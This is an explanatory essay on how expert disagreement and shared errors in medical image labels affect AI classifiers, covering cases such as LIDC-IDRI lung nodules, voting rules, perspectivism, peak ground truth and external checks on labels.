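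The formula assumes that raters make mistakes at the same rate on all items in a group, although some people are more careful than others. It also treats a rater's inconsistent answers as noise around one real opinion. But a radiologist who calls a borderline heart enlarged on Monday and normal on Friday may find either answer acceptable. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a classifier no credit for the answer a rater gives less often.

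To use the correction, an expert panel needs some images that its members rated twice. For collections without repeats, such as CIFAR-10H, the researchers estimated f from how well they could predict each person's answers from those of similar raters. That method needs many raters who labelled overlapping sets of images, which few expert panels have. If a panel's members repeat their own answers on 90 percent of images, f is about 0.05, and the correction changes a four-to-two split only from 67 percent to 69 percent. Almost all of such a panel's disagreement is between people, so the correction will hardly change the classifier's score.

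## When the whole panel is wrong or the average speaks for nobody

Showing experts the same images twice reveals how often they contradict themselves, but not a mistake they all make every time, because their answers still look consistent and agree well. When experts differ, a majority vote may discard the answers of the few who noticed something real, and an average may match no expert's view.

### A mistake that the whole panel makes

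A flat photograph doesn't directly show whether diabetes has made the centre of the retina swell, so eye doctors rely on signs such as fatty deposits. A depth scan called optical coherence tomography measures the swelling. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* compared three retina specialists' readings of photographs with scan results. The specialists found 82 to 85 percent of the swollen retinas but correctly identified only 45 to 50 percent of the others as not swollen.

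Voting would not have helped, because even if the three specialists had raised their false alarms independently, a majority vote would have wrongly flagged at least half of the retinas without swelling. More careful reading might have helped, because the photographs contained information that the specialists were not using. A program trained to predict the scan results from the photographs alone found 85 percent of the swollen retinas and correctly cleared 80 percent of the others. A program trained on the specialists' labels would probably have learned to repeat their false alarms.

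Lung nodules are a harder case to interpret. Radiologists scored the nodules in the LIDC-IDRI collection from 1 to 5 for suspicion of cancer, but the collection does not have a confirmed diagnosis for each nodule. It is still the field's main source of labels. In *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that 40 of 53 papers on classifying nodules had used it. They trained a program on its nodules, counting scores of 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant. They then tested it on 180 nodules from a Shanghai hospital, half shown by biopsy to be benign and half malignant.

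| Labels used for training | Benign nodules right (of 90) | Malignant nodules right (of 90) | Total right (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' scores | 21 | 88 | 109 |
| Biopsy results from the same hospital | 54 | 57 | 111 |
| LIDC-IDRI nodules, relabelled by their similarity to biopsied ones | 60 | 61 | 121 |

The program trained on radiologists' scores classified 109 nodules correctly, compared with the 90 it would have got right by calling every nodule malignant. It recognised only 23% of the benign nodules (a specificity of 0.23). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the radiologists who scored LIDC-IDRI leaned towards "malignant" and that the program learned this from them.

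The low total is weak evidence about the radiologists because this set of nodules was hard to judge. Doctors mostly order a biopsy when a nodule looks suspicious, so the 90 benign nodules probably looked more like cancer than ordinary benign ones do. Even a program trained on biopsy results from the same hospital got only 111 right (second row of the table), although it had few examples to learn from.

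The kinds of mistakes are more informative. The program trained on biopsies made 36 false alarms and missed 33 cancers, while the one trained on radiologists' scores made 69 false alarms and missed 2 cancers.

Even this lean does not prove that the radiologists were wrong. A score of 4 means "moderately suspicious", and they were told to imagine a 60-year-old male smoker. They might have used the scale sensibly even if only 30 percent of the nodules they scored 4 were cancer. The error would then lie in treating a 4 as "malignant". The test also covered only solid nodules, and the patients and scanners came from a different hospital and country. Having radiologists score the Shanghai nodules would have been a more direct test.

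For the last row of the table, the researchers compared each LIDC-IDRI nodule with the biopsied ones and gave it the average label of the fifth that were most similar to it. This changed the label to benign for most nodules with a score of 3 and more than half of those with a 4. The program trained on the new labels got 121 right, but a gain of 10 or 12 nodules could be chance. Zhang and colleagues say that the new labels should remain suspect until someone obtains the patients' clinical information.

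Some newer work avoids the problem by using patients' outcomes. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) judges both its program and radiologists by whether patients had cancer, with one test set of 2,159 cases from the US National Lung Screening Trial and another of 273. But *ConfTriage* (2026) still turns the LIDC-IDRI scores into "benign" and "malignant" and drops the 3s.

### Verdicts without the work behind them

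A label records what an expert concluded but not how. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, call these know-what and know-how. For 11 months they watched radiology managers at a large American hospital try out five AI tools. Most of the managers were practising radiologists. The developers had reported high scores, such as an area under the curve of 0.99 for estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays and 0.93 for finding cancer on mammograms. In the hospital's own trials, none of the five tools met the managers' expectations.

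The managers looked for reasons and noticed that the experts in the developers' studies had less information and fewer options than doctors normally have. Radiologists usually compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, but the readers in one study deliberately worked without them. A tool for breast ultrasound used two cropped images and none of the clinical details that a doctor would consider. A radiologist who is unsure can normally also order another scan or ask a colleague. Experts who can do none of this give less reliable verdicts, and a program trained on those verdicts is less reliable too.

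This may not be why the tools disappointed. The developers of both breast tools took their labels from biopsies or later follow-up, and those tools fell short too. The hospital also tested the tools against weak labels. One or two of its radiologists labelled most of the trial cases, and a manager who worked on the bone-age trial said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." Some of the tools' apparent mistakes may have been the radiologists'.

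Three of the tools went forward despite their doubtful labels, which matter less when a tool's mistakes can be tolerated. The managers thought their existing method for measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost any tool would improve on it. They also accepted some false alarms from a tool that moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue, because a radiologist still reads every image.

### Answers that nobody gave

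Voting on each question separately can produce a reading that no expert gave. For example, one radiologist might report a cloudy patch and fluid on a chest X-ray, a second might report a cloudy patch and an enlarged heart, and a third might report fluid and an enlarged heart. Each finding gets two votes out of three, so the reference label lists all three, although no radiologist reported more than two.

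Averaging numbers has a similar effect. In the bone-age trial, the hospital used the average of two radiologists' estimates. Doctors judge bone age by comparing an X-ray with an atlas, and there are several atlases. If one expert's atlas gives 10 years and the other's gives 11, the average of 10.5 is correct under neither. It would be a reasonable estimate only if both experts used the same atlas and made small mistakes in opposite directions.

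A vote can also lose knowledge that only a few people have. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 artworks from pictures. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they guess low when they are unsure. This is sensible for each of them, but a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter, so the unsure professionals outvote the few who recognised something valuable. Experts looking for a rare disease may face the same problem.

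The researchers' remedy is to ask all the experts to predict how their colleagues will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose 90 percent of dermatologists would call a lesion benign when it is benign, and 60 percent would still call it benign when it is a cancer that looks like a mole. The majority says "benign" in both cases. Dermatologists who know these figures, but not which kind of lesion they are looking at, will predict that between 60 and 90 percent of their colleagues will say "benign". If only 60 percent do, the 40 percent vote for "malignant" is higher than predicted, and "malignant" is the right answer.

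This rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions, on subjects from state capitals to 80 biopsied skin lesions. It suits large panels better than small ones, because one vote in a panel of three moves the result by 33 percentage points. It also can't help if nobody on the panel noticed the relevant clue. The advantage for skin lesions alone is uncertain, since Prelec and colleagues calculate that a study with 50 questions and 30 people would detect it only 40 percent of the time.

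Voting is still a reasonable default. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* describes research in which pooling independent opinions made diagnoses of skin lesions more accurate. The research used 16,029 diagnoses by 102 dermatologists and other medical professionals.

### The case for keeping every view

Basile and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating disagreement as something to remove. They call this position perspectivism. In its weak version, a team collects many people's views but may still reduce them to one label. In the strong version, the team keeps all the views through training and testing. Basile and colleagues expect this approach to take minority opinions into account and make programs more useful in borderline cases.

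In one study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent. Ordinary mistakes could produce the same figures, although the study has been cited as evidence that a majority vote represents few of the people behind it, if any. If 13 experts are each right 85 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right on 99.9 percent of images, and each expert disagrees with it on about 15 percent. In that case, the vote corrects mistakes without overriding anyone's considered opinion.

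Högberg and colleagues extend the argument to measurements, which also depend on people's choices. One survey of Mars counted an impact crater as "fresh" only if there were images of the spot from before and after the impact. Some equally young craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the spot before the impact. A different set of images, or a different definition of "fresh", would have produced different labels. Högberg and colleagues therefore want teams to build several ground truths for the same problem and test programs on each.

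This is a good argument against treating one set of labels as the only possible one, but it doesn't make all sets equally good. Although people choose what "fresh" means, a crater's age is a fact, and researchers with more images would date more craters correctly.

The experts' differing opinions don't have to be combined until a decision is due. This answers the practical objection that someone eventually has to turn them into one decision, such as whether to operate. It also lets clinics that share the same ratings set different thresholds for referring patients.

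A stronger objection is that some ratings are plain mistakes. The unclosed outlines that Foucart and colleagues found in the prostate collection, for example, don't reflect a difference in perspective. Basile and colleagues list separating errors from honest disagreement as an open problem. A simple start is to show dissenters their answers again. Those who withdraw an answer at once probably made a mistake, while those who give a reason for it may have seen something the others missed.

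Larger panels cost more, and even a panel of 12 would leave the most disputed images undecided. For yes-or-no questions, Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters, four times the common panel of three, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. At the usual 5 percent level, however, 12 people have to split at least ten to two before the majority is significant.

Keeping each expert's ratings separate can also make the experts identifiable. Researchers studying hate speech have grouped raters by their answers and found patterns that help to identify the raters' social backgrounds. Five radiologists from one hospital could be easier to recognise, and anyone with the biopsy results could work out how often each was wrong.

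### Which targets need several answers

The case for accepting several answers is weakest when the label stands for a hidden fact. If one doctor calls a tumour benign and another calls it malignant, one of them is wrong. Individual ratings are still worth keeping because the dissenter may be right, but they are competing estimates of one answer.

Basile and colleagues use agreement among raters to help place a task on their spectrum from subjective to objective, which can mislead a team when the answer is a fact that raters can't see directly. *Deep Learning to Distinguish ABCA4-Related Stargardt Disease from PRPH2-Related Pseudo-Stargardt Pattern Dystrophy* concerns two inherited eye diseases that look alike. Four doctors tried to tell them apart from images of the retina, and their agreement coefficient was only 0.24. That would put the task towards the subjective end, but a genetic test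 settles every case. The two more experienced doctors matched the test 82 percent of the time on average, and the two trainees 72 percent.

Grades and other professional conventions fall in between. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses plasma cells, a type of blood cell that doctors count in bone marrow to diagnose the cancer multiple myeloma. The diagnosis requires that plasma cells make up at least 10 percent of the cells, but experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently. If a sample of 500 cells has 40 clear plasma cells and 20 borderline ones, the share is 8 percent without the borderline cells and 12 percent with them. A majority vote on each cell would hide the fact that the diagnosis depends on how people read an unclear rule. Keeping the separate ratings would reveal this dependence, and the profession could then clarify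 the rule so that a single answer makes sense again.

The case for keeping every view is strongest when the labels are opinions, such as whether a picture is attractive. If half of a group gives a picture 1 out of 5 and the other half gives it 5, the average of 3 matches nobody's opinion. A website that must show everyone the same picture still has to choose one, but keeping the individual ratings at least lets its owners see that half of their visitors will dislike it.

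### Peak ground truth

If labels contain mistakes, at some point a program can only match them better by copying the mistakes. *Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (Kofler, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) defines the peak as the point beyond which a closer match to the labels no longer improves a program's results in the real world. The paper includes a sketch, not based on measurements, in which results get worse after the peak. The position of the peak differs from task to task. The scoring method can also cause a peak if it rewards something that doesn't matter in practice.

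They suggest estimating the peak by taking the agreement between different raters as its lower limit and raters' agreement with themselves as its upper limit. For Lobandi and colleagues' photographs of data-centre hardware, two annotators agreed on 74 percent of images and one annotator repeated an earlier answer on 84 percent. The peak for a program scored against one annotator's labels would lie between those figures. The best classifier in that study scored 65 percent, so it probably still had room for real improvement.

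The estimate is too high when raters share a mistake, as Kofler and colleagues point out. If experts all make the same error every time, they agree perfectly with each other and with themselves, so the estimated peak would be 100 percent. These are also the easiest errors for a program to copy. It can't learn from its training images which labels in a separate test set contain random slips, but if the same panel labelled both sets, it can learn the panel's habits and score higher by repeating them. The method is therefore useful for detecting careless labelling, but it can't detect mistaken beliefs that the whole panel shares.

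### Checking the labels from outside

The best protection against shared error is an external check on some of the images, which needs to include a random sample of those the panel cleared. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nodules are cancer and a panel marks 200 as suspicious, including 80 of the cancers. If the team biopsies only those 200, it will find the 120 false alarms but none of the 20 missed cancers. A random sample of 80 of the other 800 nodules would contain about two missed cancers, from which the team could estimate that there are about 20 in all. With such small numbers, the estimate is rough.

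Doctors don't biopsy harmless-looking nodules just to check a label, so these nodules usually need follow-up instead. *Training Set Augmentation and Biology-Aware Harmonization Improve Radiomic Models for Lung Cancer* (2024) counts a nodule without a biopsy as "presumed benign" only if it showed no signs of becoming malignant and the patient had at least three later scans. Biopsy results can also be uncertain, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue and pathologists disagree about borderline cases.

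When no external check exists, a second panel from another hospital or school can reveal habits peculiar to the first. Comparing programs trained on the two panels' labels is difficult, though. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) corrected the labels in collections of street scenes and everyday photographs, and found that programs generally scored best on whichever version they had learned from. An independent comparison would therefore need a third set of labels or a different task. Some programs trained on the corrected labels improved on both versions, which is better evidence that the corrections helped.

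A team can also score each program against several reference labels, such as a majority vote, the result of a discussion and a second panel's answers. If one program comes first every time, the choice of label hardly matters for the ranking. If the order changes, the team has to decide which label best fits the program's purpose. It should name its main reference label before seeing any scores, or it may be tempted to choose the most flattering one. Högberg and colleagues acknowledge that extra reference labels cost money, but would weigh this against the consequences of overestimating how well a program works. However many labels a team uses, none will reveal an error that every expert makes.

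Published individual ratings are most useful when each expert keeps the same code throughout the collection. Researchers who use LIDC-IDRI can't assume that "reader 1" is the same radiologist on every scan, so they can't measure one person's habits across the collection. Consistent codes also make experts easier to identify, so a team should get the experts' consent and publish only broad descriptions of them. If the panel is very small, it may be safer to share the ratings only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

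The last safeguard is a written record. Basile and colleagues recommend reporting how many people rated the images, their profession and experience, any payment, the instructions, how long the work took, the working conditions, how closely the raters agreed, and the rule used to turn their ratings into labels. Listing what the experts could see, such as earlier scans, would also help.

The law may encourage this kind of record-keeping. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires high-quality data, with documentation of how it is managed. But Gitau notes that the Act does not define quality for images that are inherently ambiguous. A complete record won't correct a wrong label, but later researchers can use it to see where to look for errors if biopsies begin to contradict the panel.
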